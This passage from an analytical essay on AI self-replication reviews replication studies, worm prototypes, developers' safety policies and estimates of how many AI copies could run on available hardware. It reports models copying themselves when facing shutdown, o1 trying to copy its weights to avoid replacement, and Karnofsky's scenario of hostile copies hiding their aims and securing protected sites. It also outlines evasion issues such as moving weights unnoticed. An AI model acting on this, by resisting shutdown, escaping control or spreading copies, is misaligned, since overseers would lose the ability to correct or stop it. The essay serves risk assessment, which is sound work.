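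A year later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves: Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that Llama produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. The models dealt with missing files and software conflicts, sometimes by stopping other programs or restarting the system. The result drew attention partly because OpenAI and Google had rated their own, stronger models at the lowest level of risk for self-replication.

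The Fudan researchers made several of the steps easy. They gave the models tools for working with the operating system and told them to replicate. In one scenario, the model had to copy itself if it detected that it was about to be shut down, and in the other, each copy had to make a further copy. The models worked on machines they could already use, so they never had to find hardware or get past anyone's security. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the study, notes that the copies went to a separate filesystem and that the statistics had gaps. The experiment establishes that models of that generation could handle the installation, but not that Qwen was better at it than Llama. With only ten trials, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 19 to 81 per cent for Llama and from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent for Qwen.

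METR's analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, had considered the steps that Fudan left out. In its scenario, copies of a capable model escape human control, earn money (through online fraud, for example), use it to obtain more hardware, and spread across many small sites so that the authorities cannot easily find them all. METR found no decisive barrier to the number of copies growing very large, but it gave this threat lower priority than some others.

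There is a good case for that ranking. A large population of rogue copies does great harm only if the copies have a very harmful ability, such as helping to build a weapon or disabling infrastructure. A model with that ability is already dangerous in the hands of a criminal group or a government, which may well have more compute than the rogue copies and does not have to hide from everyone. It therefore makes sense to test for that ability directly. The weakness of this reasoning is that a scattered population of copies, unlike a criminal group or a government, may offer nobody to arrest or negotiate with.

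### Testing the steps separately

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a more systematic approach in 2025. *RepliBench*, a benchmark by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, extracting model weights from where they are stored, setting up copies on new hardware, and keeping those copies running for a long time. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families. The five leading models tested could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and extract weights from behind simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

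The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families. This sounds like a high score for a model that posed no credible threat, but the score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model with a probability p of success on each independent attempt solves the task with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which reaches 50 per cent when p is only about 6.7 per cent. Ten attempts are realistic for a step such as installing software, where a failure costs little. They are less realistic for a step such as passing an identity check, where a failure may alert somebody.

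AISI later said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success on its replication tasks had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. This is the best evidence of a trend, because one organisation tracked the same abilities over time. But a model that succeeds at 60 per cent of the component tasks would not replicate itself 60 per cent of the time. If replication took four steps and the model had an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four 13 per cent of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and an agent can retry some of them, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

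### Installing copies on vulnerable machines

Two studies in 2026 combined these steps and included breaking into the target machine. One was *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. In this study, agents had to break into a vulnerable machine and start a model there, along with the prompt and software the new copy would need to do the same to another machine.

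Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion weights, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts while running on a single A100, a data-centre chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. The larger but earlier Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, had the highest success rate, at 81 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent.

The closed models were not copying themselves, however. They had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better than Qwen at setting up a copy, but what it left behind was a Qwen model with Qwen's abilities. If that model then did no better than the open-weight models did in their own trials, it would succeed at most about a third of the time, and the chance of two successful steps in a row would be about

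0.81 × 0.33 ≈ 0.27

This resembles von Neumann's puzzle about machines that can only build machines simpler than themselves. The Qwen results are lower but better evidence of self-replication, because in those tests the copy had the same weights as the original.

Palisade used deliberately vulnerable targets, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The website Live in the Future adds that a competent administrator would have fixed the flaws, the targets already had suitable chips, and the agents' commands ran without human review. Few machines outside a laboratory would have both such weak security and such expensive hardware.

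The other study, a preprint from June, comes closer to a system that gets its computing power from the machines it takes over. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a prototype worm that ran open-weight models on the machines it had compromised and used those models to plan its attack on the next target. In the newsletter *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) calls the result a self-sustaining virus because the models run on the victims' own chips.

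Clark gives success rates for each stage, apparently for the same worm. The agent found a weakness about 80 per cent of the time, exploited it about 53 per cent of the time, and then replicated 88 per cent of the time. Multiplied together, these give an overall rate of about 37 per cent. Exploiting the weakness was therefore the hardest stage and replication the easiest, though the researchers had made replication easier by supplying ready-made tools.

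Whether a worm spreads depends on how many attempts each copy gets, as well as on its success rate. If a copy can try n targets before somebody stops it, and succeeds with probability p each time, it leaves n × p new copies on average. The population tends to grow if this number is above 1, which takes three attempts at a success rate of 37 per cent and seventeen at 6 per cent, the lowest of Palisade's figures. The number of attempts depends mostly on how quickly defenders notice, so tests on a network without active defenders cannot measure it.

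### Anthropic's television boxes

The studies by Palisade and by Guan and colleagues relied on machines with powerful chips, which are scarce and usually belong to organisations that look after them. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). The study considered whether AI models could replicate without such machines, using cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. Zhou and Freeman ran separate experiments on parts of the process, but did not demonstrate a small model spreading across such devices.

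Zhou and Freeman tested whether the hardware was good enough by connecting fifteen Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. They divided Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model with 26 billion weights, across the boxes, with two layers on each. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 18 words a minute. That is slower than most people type, but speed matters less for an agent working unattended, because no one is waiting for its answers.

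Another experiment tested whether a small model could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, succeeded on eight of nine types, an impressive result for so small a model. The nine types included Apple computers, a gaming PC and data-centre chips from Google and AMD, so not all were cheap household devices. When each generation of copies passed on notes about its failed attempts, the success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent, according to IT-Administrator's *Billighardware als KI-Brutstätte*. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no measurable difference, because the small models often failed to ask the right questions.

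The last experiment tested the whole sequence on a closed network of eight simulated Android devices. An agent started on one device and had to move to the others, setting up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five runs and seven in the remaining run. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. With so few runs, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 28 and 99 per cent.

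GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices. It ran on a separate server throughout, and the model it installed on each device was Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundredth of its size. So GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, and the small models it installed did not do the spreading. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. The experiment therefore shows a program spreading while it calls a model hosted elsewhere. The study's warning is about a different kind of copying, in which the weights travel too and "there's no centralized point to shut off".

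Zhou and Freeman also removed most of the difficulty of breaking in by leaving the devices without password protection. In a passage that La Nouvelle Tribune quotes in French, they acknowledge that this makes the result an upper bound on real-world success. They simplified this step because earlier work had already shown small models breaking into machines. That is a fair reason to study installation separately, but the result doesn't show how often one small model could break in and then complete the installation.

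Even if a small model could do every step itself, it would spread slowly on the television boxes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a running model on them. At 0.39 tokens a second, that is enough time for about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of reading errors, trying fixes and starting again. The smaller Qwen model would need 28 to 51 hours. Conventional malware can start running within seconds, as Tom's Hardware points out, and can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes. Anthropic estimates that two million captured boxes would have only about as much computing power as forty high-end AI chips.

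### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman wrote that models small enough for such devices cannot yet replicate reliably, and that models able to do so are too large. Models with up to 30 billion weights can carry out many of the steps, but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect this to change soon. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after".

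The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for general ability. It assumes that a small model with GLM-5.2's score would also have its ability to replicate. That may be wrong, because small models can do well on short benchmark questions and still lose track during a task that takes 100,000 tokens. A small model trained specifically for such tasks might also succeed with a lower score. The threshold is also uncertain because it is based on one model that succeeded and several that failed. Zhou and Freeman treat the date as a rough estimate.

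Outside experts interviewed for Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* at the end of October found the general direction believable. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, would have guessed the summer of 2027, but said Anthropic might know more about current research than he does. Michael Bailey, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, also expects self-replicating models to appear, but is unsure whether they will have the consequences Anthropic describes. He doubted that the tests justified the term "self-replicating", because they included models split across several devices and the break-in was trivial. He expects AI to change the economics of attack and defence more than the attacks themselves.

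Bailey's objection to the label matters because it affects how quickly the number of copies can grow. If a copy of Gemma needs fifteen boxes, it has to capture fifteen more to make a second copy. It also stops working, or has to repair itself, when one of its boxes goes offline, and people often unplug television boxes. A model that fits on a single device would avoid this problem, but would have to be much smaller.

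The forecast's date has not yet arrived, and there is little new evidence on whether it will prove correct. In November, La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical and said the gap between the two sizes of model had not closed. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic had not seen a complete rogue replicator when it published the study. A small model that matched GLM-5.2's benchmark score in December would confirm only part of the forecast. Running that model on the television boxes and letting it attempt the whole sequence by itself would be a more informative test.

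The study followed a much stronger claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who raised the possibility in September 2026 that AI could take over "the entire internet" within a year through "a persistent botnet" (a network of compromised devices under common control). The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the warning surprised security specialists, and that the October study appeared to be the first attempt to explain how this might happen.

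The study offers limited support for Amodei's warning. It makes a slow botnet of poorly secured household devices look plausible in the near future, and such a botnet could persist because many of these devices never receive security updates. But household devices are a small part of the internet, and Zhou and Freeman did not show a model replicating through commercial data centres. They suggested that a replicator might later break into data centres to speed up its growth, but it would have to defeat much better defences there than those of an open television box.

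### File sizes and soft targets

The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly raised two doubts about Palisade's results in May, and both also apply to the October study. One is that the targets were much easier to break into than real companies' networks, a point Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* also reports. The other is that moving a model's weights around a company's network each time the system captures a new machine would be conspicuous, because the weights take up many gigabytes, while an ordinary worm may take up less space than a photograph.

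The file-size objection is more serious for some models and locations than others. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3.5-122B takes up 244 gigabytes, which would take more than five hours to transfer over a 100-megabit connection. Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes. People often compress weights to half a byte each, at some loss of quality, which shrinks a 26-billion-weight model to about 13 gigabytes. A transfer of that size would stand out on an office network at night, but on a television box it is about as much data as four or five hours of high-definition video.

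A replicator can also avoid sending the weights from one victim to the next. Zhou and Freeman note that a compromised machine could download an open-weight model from a public website, as thousands of developers do every day, and that not every captured device needs to hold a model. These are reasonable replies, but both approaches have drawbacks. If every copy downloads its weights from the same few websites, the owners of those websites can see the pattern and block it. A device that doesn't hold a model depends on one that does. A model split across fifteen machines has to send data between them for every token it produces, so the unusual traffic continues for as long as the copy runs. Tom's Hardware expects this traffic to make such a network very easy to detect.

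Many real devices are as poorly secured as the test targets, which is the best reply to the objection that those targets were too easy. A botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, most of them unbranded television boxes. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that owners often cannot repair such devices and have to throw them away. An unsecured television box is therefore a fairly realistic target, even if Palisade's badly secured machine with a data-centre chip is not.

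This reply works for cheap devices, but they can barely run a model. Machines that can run a capable model quickly are expensive and harder to capture, because their owners have good reason to watch them and someone will notice when a costly chip is busy with unexplained work. A replicator would benefit from better small models, which could run on weaker hardware, and from greater skill at breaking into well-guarded machines. Both are improving fast enough that the present difficulty may not last long, though defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses.

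### Ability and inclination

In the Fudan and Palisade experiments, people told the AI system to copy itself. BGR argues that the system in the Fudan experiment was doing what it was built to do when it followed that order. The results are evidence that these systems are able to copy themselves, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a system would do so without being asked.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to measure the inclination separately. They gave agents realistic jobs in which making copies was an available action but not the goal. One job was to keep a service running as demand rose and fell, which can call for more copies at busy times. In other scenarios, the agent faced the threat of termination. The researchers measured how often an agent made more copies than the job required and how many extra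 it made, then combined the two into a risk score. More than half of the 21 models scored above 0.5, the researchers' chosen safety limit.

This shows that systems can make too many copies without a direct instruction. It is weaker evidence that they want to survive or spread. A cautious engineer who expects a surge in demand also sets up more machines than are needed, and an agent that does so may simply have misjudged the demand. The scenarios in which agents faced termination are closer to what people worry about, but the researchers had made copying an ordinary, permitted action there too. None of the agents had to break a rule or get past security to copy itself.

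Futurism describes an earlier simulation in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive when it learned that it faced shutdown. OpenAI's December 2024 safety report on its o1 model indicates how often this happened. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, gave o1 a strong goal and let it find evidence that its developers would replace it. In about 2 per cent of cases, the model tried to copy what it took to be its weights. The test was designed to provoke this, but if the same situation ever arises in ordinary use, a company that runs a million copies a day cannot ignore even a rare behaviour.

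An AI system with no inclination to copy itself could still do so if a person instructed it to. Experts told Live Science that they worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate known techniques than about a system running wild by itself. In the criminal case, the first copy pursues its creator's aims, and every later copy receives the same instructions. The creator might still lose control, since it could be impossible to recall copies from thousands of other people's machines. An unauthorised population of copies could therefore arise well before any AI system had a lasting tendency to create one, although the copies' aims would at first be those of a person.

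### Replication in developers' safety policies

The leading developers publish policies that list dangerous abilities and the steps the developers will take when a model reaches them. Replication used to be prominent in these policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that showed early signs of the ability to replicate on its own. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, placed a model that could survive and replicate in the wild at its highest level of risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself.

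Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reduced the role of replication in their policies. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities, which led to further testing but no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. According to Live in the Future, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped replication entirely. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of research topics, which it studies without a fixed threshold. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision no longer had a separate threshold for replication and focused on other abilities, such as speeding up AI research.

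Live in the Future treats this as a retreat, noting that Palisade reported Claude's 81 per cent success rate only three months after Anthropic's change. The timing looks bad, but the 81 per cent is how often Claude installed Qwen. A threshold in Anthropic's policy would not have stopped anyone from downloading Qwen, which did the same task on its own in up to a third of attempts. Securing the weights file may also do more to prevent unauthorised copies of a closed model than a rule about the model's abilities.

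A threshold is still useful because it obliges a company to test each new model and to decide in advance what result would be unacceptable. Without one, the evidence depends on whichever researchers choose to study the question, and they can usually test only the models and conditions available to them. No published experiment described here has measured whether a leading closed model could get its own weights past its developer's real defences, and developers are best placed to test this.

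## How many copies could run at once

An AI system that could copy itself reliably could still run only as many copies as it had hardware for. A one-terabyte disk can store seven copies of a 140-gigabyte weights file, but running even one copy requires loading the weights into processors' fast memory. A model of that size needs two of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Several copies can share the loaded weights, so the second needs less additional hardware than the first, but each copy uses some of the chips' time for every token it produces.

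### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Much of the earlier writing about AI takeover, including Bostrom's, imagined a machine far more intelligent than any person. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that numbers alone could be enough. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposed that a developer builds a system that can do more or less anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Then

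10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

so the compute that trained the system could also run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky considered this only a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could look for cheaper ways to run themselves. He compared them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Governments would presumably worry about such people even if none of them could ever come here.

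The argument has several assumptions. Training has to cost far more than running, and the same hardware has to be usable for both. Each copy has to be about as capable as a skilled person. Karnofsky also stipulates that the copies work together against humanity, in order to ask what would happen if they did. (Whether copies would share aims is a separate question.)

Karnofsky's two figures come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much compute human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. He used a training run ten times larger than the report's central estimate of what would be available in 2036, and a tenth of its central estimate of the compute needed to run each copy. If a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP were enough and each copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the count would fall from 300 million to about 3 million. Karnofsky points out, however,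 that the report's central assumptions would raise his count, because under them human-level AI needs much more training and arrives later. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

A population of 300 million copies would be smaller than that of the United States, but it could grow from a single copy far faster than any country has grown, because adding copies only requires starting programs on machines that already exist.

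In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei made a similar estimate with fewer but more capable copies. He wrote that the resources used to train a powerful AI model could run "millions of instances" of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He said this matched the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. He also imagined a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and asked what a national security adviser should make of it. Amodei's scenario is a weaker test of Karnofsky's idea that numbers would be enough, because the copies are already superhuman.

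### Counting the copies

Karnofsky's sum gives copy-years, which are different from the number of copies running at once. If his 10³⁰ FLOP training run took 90 days instead of a year, the developer would need about four times as many chips, and those chips could run 1.3 billion copies at the same time. To count simultaneous copies, divide the training compute by the training time, which gives the operations the hardware performs each second. Then divide by the operations per second that one copy needs:

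copies = training compute / (training time × operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs of 2025 by outside estimates, and suppose that it lasted 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The hardware performed about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Running a model takes roughly two operations per token for each weight it uses, so a model that uses 200 billion weights needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 10 tokens a second, or about 450 words a minute, the result is

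5 × 10²⁶ / (7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹¹ × 10) ≈ 16 million copies

The hardware produces about 160 million tokens a second in total, however the operator divides them among copies. It could run 1.6 million copies at 100 tokens a second each, or 160 million at 1 token a second. A claim about millions of copies means little unless it also gives their speed. People speak at a little over 3 tokens a second, so if that counts as human speed, this hardware could run about 5 million copies at 10 times human speed or 500,000 at 100 times. Amodei's "millions" is plausible for a cluster of this size at the lower of his two speeds.

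Spreading the same training run over more days lowers the count, because the run needs fewer chips. If it took 180 days, it needed only half as many, and those chips could run 8 million copies.

The number of operations per token is the least certain figure, because developers of closed models rarely disclose how large their models are. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation each copy needs. However, under a well-known rule of thumb from 2022, developers get the most from a given amount of training computation by using about 20 tokens of training text per weight. Since training takes about six operations per weight per token, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then produce a model with some 2 trillion weights, all used for every token, and the hardware could run only 1.6 million copies. Under this rule, a training run a hundred times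 larger would produce a model with ten times as many weights, so the number of copies would rise tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

The formula also assumes that chips are as productive when they run a model as when they train it, which is usually too optimistic. To produce a token, a chip has to read the weights from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators compensate by batching, which means processing text from many copies together so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. But each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on, which limits the size of the batch. If the hardware were only a quarter as productive when running copies as it was during training, the estimate would fall from 16 million copies to 4 million.

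In the unfavourable case, where the model has 2 trillion weights and the hardware is a quarter as productive, about 400,000 copies could run at once. If the model used only 20 billion weights per token, 160 million could run, but a model that small might not be capable enough for the number to matter. Even 400,000 copies would outnumber the employees of most large companies.

### The world's AI chips

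A developer can run copies on hardware beyond what it used for one training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, measures AI compute in H100 equivalents, which weight each chip by how many operations it can perform relative to an Nvidia H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world total was more than 15 million in data published in January 2026, and that those chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million worldwide.

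Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These figures count chips that vendors have delivered, including some not yet installed, and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, exclude chips smuggled into China.

The companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google uses much of its own for search, advertising and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for all purposes at the end of 2025. The table below converts its central estimates into numbers of copies. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, and the conversion assumes that chips running models achieve a fifth of that rate. One chip can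 then run 100 copies of the model in the worked example, or four using Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs.

| User | H100 equivalents | Copies as in the worked example | Copies at Karnofsky's running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 174 million | 7.0 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 158 million | 6.3 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 119 million | 4.8 million |
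| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 100 million | 4.0 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 62 million | 2.5 million |
| World (approximate) | 20 million | 2 billion | 80 million |

The estimates are rough. For example, Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million. Even so, the estimates show that running Karnofsky's 300 million copies would have taken nearly four times as many AI chips as existed in the world at the end of 2025. At the current rate of construction, that many chips may not take long to build. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, doubling roughly every six months.

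Developers can move compute from training to running models fairly easily. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool, and that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Whole data centres can also change use. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that SpaceX leased Colossus 1, the cluster built for the Grok models, to Anthropic. Anthropic planned to use the cluster's more than 220,000 chips mainly to serve Claude customers. These cases support Karnofsky's assumption that training hardware can later run copies. But a developer that used all its chips to run copies would have to pause training and research.

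### Copies on stolen devices

An AI system that had to steal its hardware would have far less to work with. In Anthropic's experiment with Android television boxes, fifteen boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. Suppose a system captured two million similar devices, about as many as the Kimwolf botnet infected, and organised them into groups of fifteen:

2,000,000 / 15 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second

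That is enough for about 5,200 copies at 10 tokens a second, compared with 16 million on the training cluster. The copies would also be much less capable, since the boxes ran a model that uses only about 4 billion weights for each token instead of 200 billion. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate of about 133,000 copies. That estimate counts each group of fifteen as one copy, however slowly it runs, so both figures are for the same fleet.

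Total output could be higher if each group of fifteen boxes worked on several texts at once. Each box runs its own layers and passes the results to the next, so with only one text, fourteen boxes are idle at any moment. With fifteen texts per group, total output could rise to at most about 780,000 tokens a second, equivalent to 78,000 copies at 10 tokens a second. Each text would still advance at only 0.39 tokens a second, and the boxes, with only 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory each, may not be able to hold the data for that many texts.

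Two other factors reduce the number. Only two-thirds of the Kimwolf devices were television boxes, according to Krebs on Security (2026), and if the rest were unsuitable, the 5,200 copies would fall to about 3,500. Boxes also went offline at night and during holidays, according to QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed*, so the whole botnet was never online at once. If each box is online 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen in a group are online together only 46 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁵). If each is online 90 per cent of the time, this falls to 21 per cent. Spare boxes with the same layers would help, but would leave fewer devices to form other groups.

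### Growth until the hardware runs out

A population that doubles every few days becomes enormous on paper. The logistic equation describes what happens when it can use only a fixed amount of hardware:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of copies, r is the growth rate when free hardware is plentiful, and K is the largest number of copies the hardware can support. While N is small relative to K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, fewer machines remain to capture and growth slows toward zero.

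Zhou and Freeman expect a population of replicators on household devices to take days to double. Suppose doubling takes five days and there are 133,000 possible groups of boxes. Starting from one group, the population reaches half the maximum after about 85 days and 90 per cent after about 101. Unlimited exponential growth would have produced 1.2 million groups by day 101, nine times the maximum. Doubling the number of vulnerable devices would double the final population but add only five days to the time needed to reach half of it.

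Defenders can lower the final number, and sometimes stop the growth altogether, by cleaning up infected devices. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of infections by Mirai, an older botnet, were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined the affected customers, compared with 74 per cent when nobody notified them. At steady rates, infections would have halved every 3.8 days with quarantine and every 7.2 days without notification.

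If copies disappear at a rate m, the population settles at K(1 − m/r). At the slower clean-up rate, a replicator that would otherwise double every five days would level off at about 41,000 groups instead of 133,000. At the faster rate, m is larger than r and the population dies out. The comparison with Mirai probably overstates how well defenders would do, because restarting a device removed Mirai, while a replicator could store itself permanently or reinfect cleaned devices. But it suggests that slow replication could be a serious weakness.

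K, the number of copies that data centres can run at once, increases as companies build more chips or if someone finds a way to run the same model with fewer operations. Karnofsky expects copies to contribute to both, by earning money for hardware and by doing research on efficiency. Chips take months to make and data centres take longer to build, so a population that had filled the existing hardware in days would have to wait for more. Research on efficiency could be faster because it needs no new factories, but its speed depends on how much the additional copies add to the work.

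### Why a thousand copies do less than a thousand times the work

Some jobs divide almost perfectly. A thousand copies can answer a thousand customers' letters in the time one copy takes to answer one. Other jobs have steps that must happen in order or that take a fixed time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the effect of such steps in 1967. If a fraction p of a job can be shared among n workers and the rest cannot, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

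1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a research project would take one copy 100 days, including 5 days of waiting for cells to grow in a laboratory. A thousand copies could finish it in about 5.1 days, roughly 20 times faster, but sixteen million copies would still need 5 days because the cells would grow no faster.

Research has a further problem, which is that people working on the same question tend to duplicate one another's work. Economists often describe this by treating research output as a power of the number of researchers:

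output ∝ Lᵠ, with φ between 0 and 1

If φ is 0.5, a thousand researchers produce only about 32 times as much as one. If φ is 0.8, they produce about 250 times as much. Economists don't agree on the right value, and nobody knows what it would be for copies of an AI model. It may be lower than for people, because identical copies are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, or higher, because copies might be better at dividing up the work. Copies that study how to run models more efficiently also need chips for their experiments, which leaves fewer chips for running copies.

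These limits apply to people too, which reduces how much they weaken Karnofsky's argument. Working-age people would outnumber his 300 million copies by about 16 to 1. If φ is 0.5 and everyone in both groups did research, the copies would produce about a quarter as much as the people. Only a small share of people do research, so the copies could well produce more. Diminishing returns are a stronger objection to the idea that the copies would quickly make themselves far more numerous or capable, since doubling the number of copies would less than double the pace of research. Large numbers would be most useful for work that divides easily, such as running many businesses at once or monitoring millions of people individually.

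### Switching off the servers

Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to turn off the servers they own would make things harder for hostile copies, but he doesn't find it very reassuring. He expects companies to use AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, possibly even to control robots and weapons. Hostile copies could behave well while their numbers grew, much as opponents of a government may wait to revolt until many can act together. Before acting openly, the copies would need at least one site where nobody would shut them down. Karnofsky suggests that they might get one through human allies who rent or own the servers, by hiding their activity on a company's machines, or by making a deal with a government. They could then build up resources there until an attack on the site looked too dangerous.

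He also considers a case where people are more cautious and give AI only a small share of the world's compute. One escaped system might then find a great deal of unused hardware, which Carl Shulman compares to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". At present, there is not much spare AI hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic told investors its customers want more compute than it has. Escaped copies would have to outbid paying customers for chips or take them from someone who would probably notice.

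Karnofsky argues that a "relatively modest" amount of protected property could house a huge population. That depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. In the worked example, a million copies need about 10,000 H100s. At Colossus 1's ratio of power to chips, these would draw around 14 megawatts, as much as 11,000 average American homes. A site of that size could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre if its human owner cooperated. At Karnofsky's own estimate of computing power per copy, a million copies would need 250,000 H100s and about 340 megawatts, more than Colossus 1, and a site that large would be hard to overlook. Running 300 million copies, the number he gives, would take about 100 gigawatts. Copies that need this much computing power could become numerous only with the support, or at least the tolerance, of very large companies or governments.

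A company that knew its copies were hostile could shut down most of them quickly, because they run in a fairly small number of known buildings. The cloud companies that own the chips could do so even if the developer refused. No one can shut down stolen household devices centrally, but they can support only a few thousand copies of a weak model at the worked example's speed. The objection is therefore strongest for copies in data centers, where most of them would run.

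But shutting down servers also requires somebody to recognise the danger in time and accept the losses. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion, so acting on a mistaken suspicion could be very expensive, and customers would lose the service too. If the company couldn't tell the hostile copies from the useful ones, it might have to switch off all of them. Competing companies and governments would have their own AI systems, which might help them detect or contain the hostile copies. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if those systems joined the hostile copies.

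## Whether copying lets a system and its aims outlast death

A large population of copies matters more if it can last. Death has limited how long one person's aims could direct a state. According to the argument from copying, an AI system escapes this limit because another machine can take over whenever one breaks.

### Mortal and immortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton's talk abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* gives the technical basis for the claim that copying lets a system outlast death. Digital computers use a lot of energy and must be manufactured very precisely, but physically different machines can run exactly the same model. The model's knowledge therefore survives the loss of any one machine, and Hinton calls such a model immortal.

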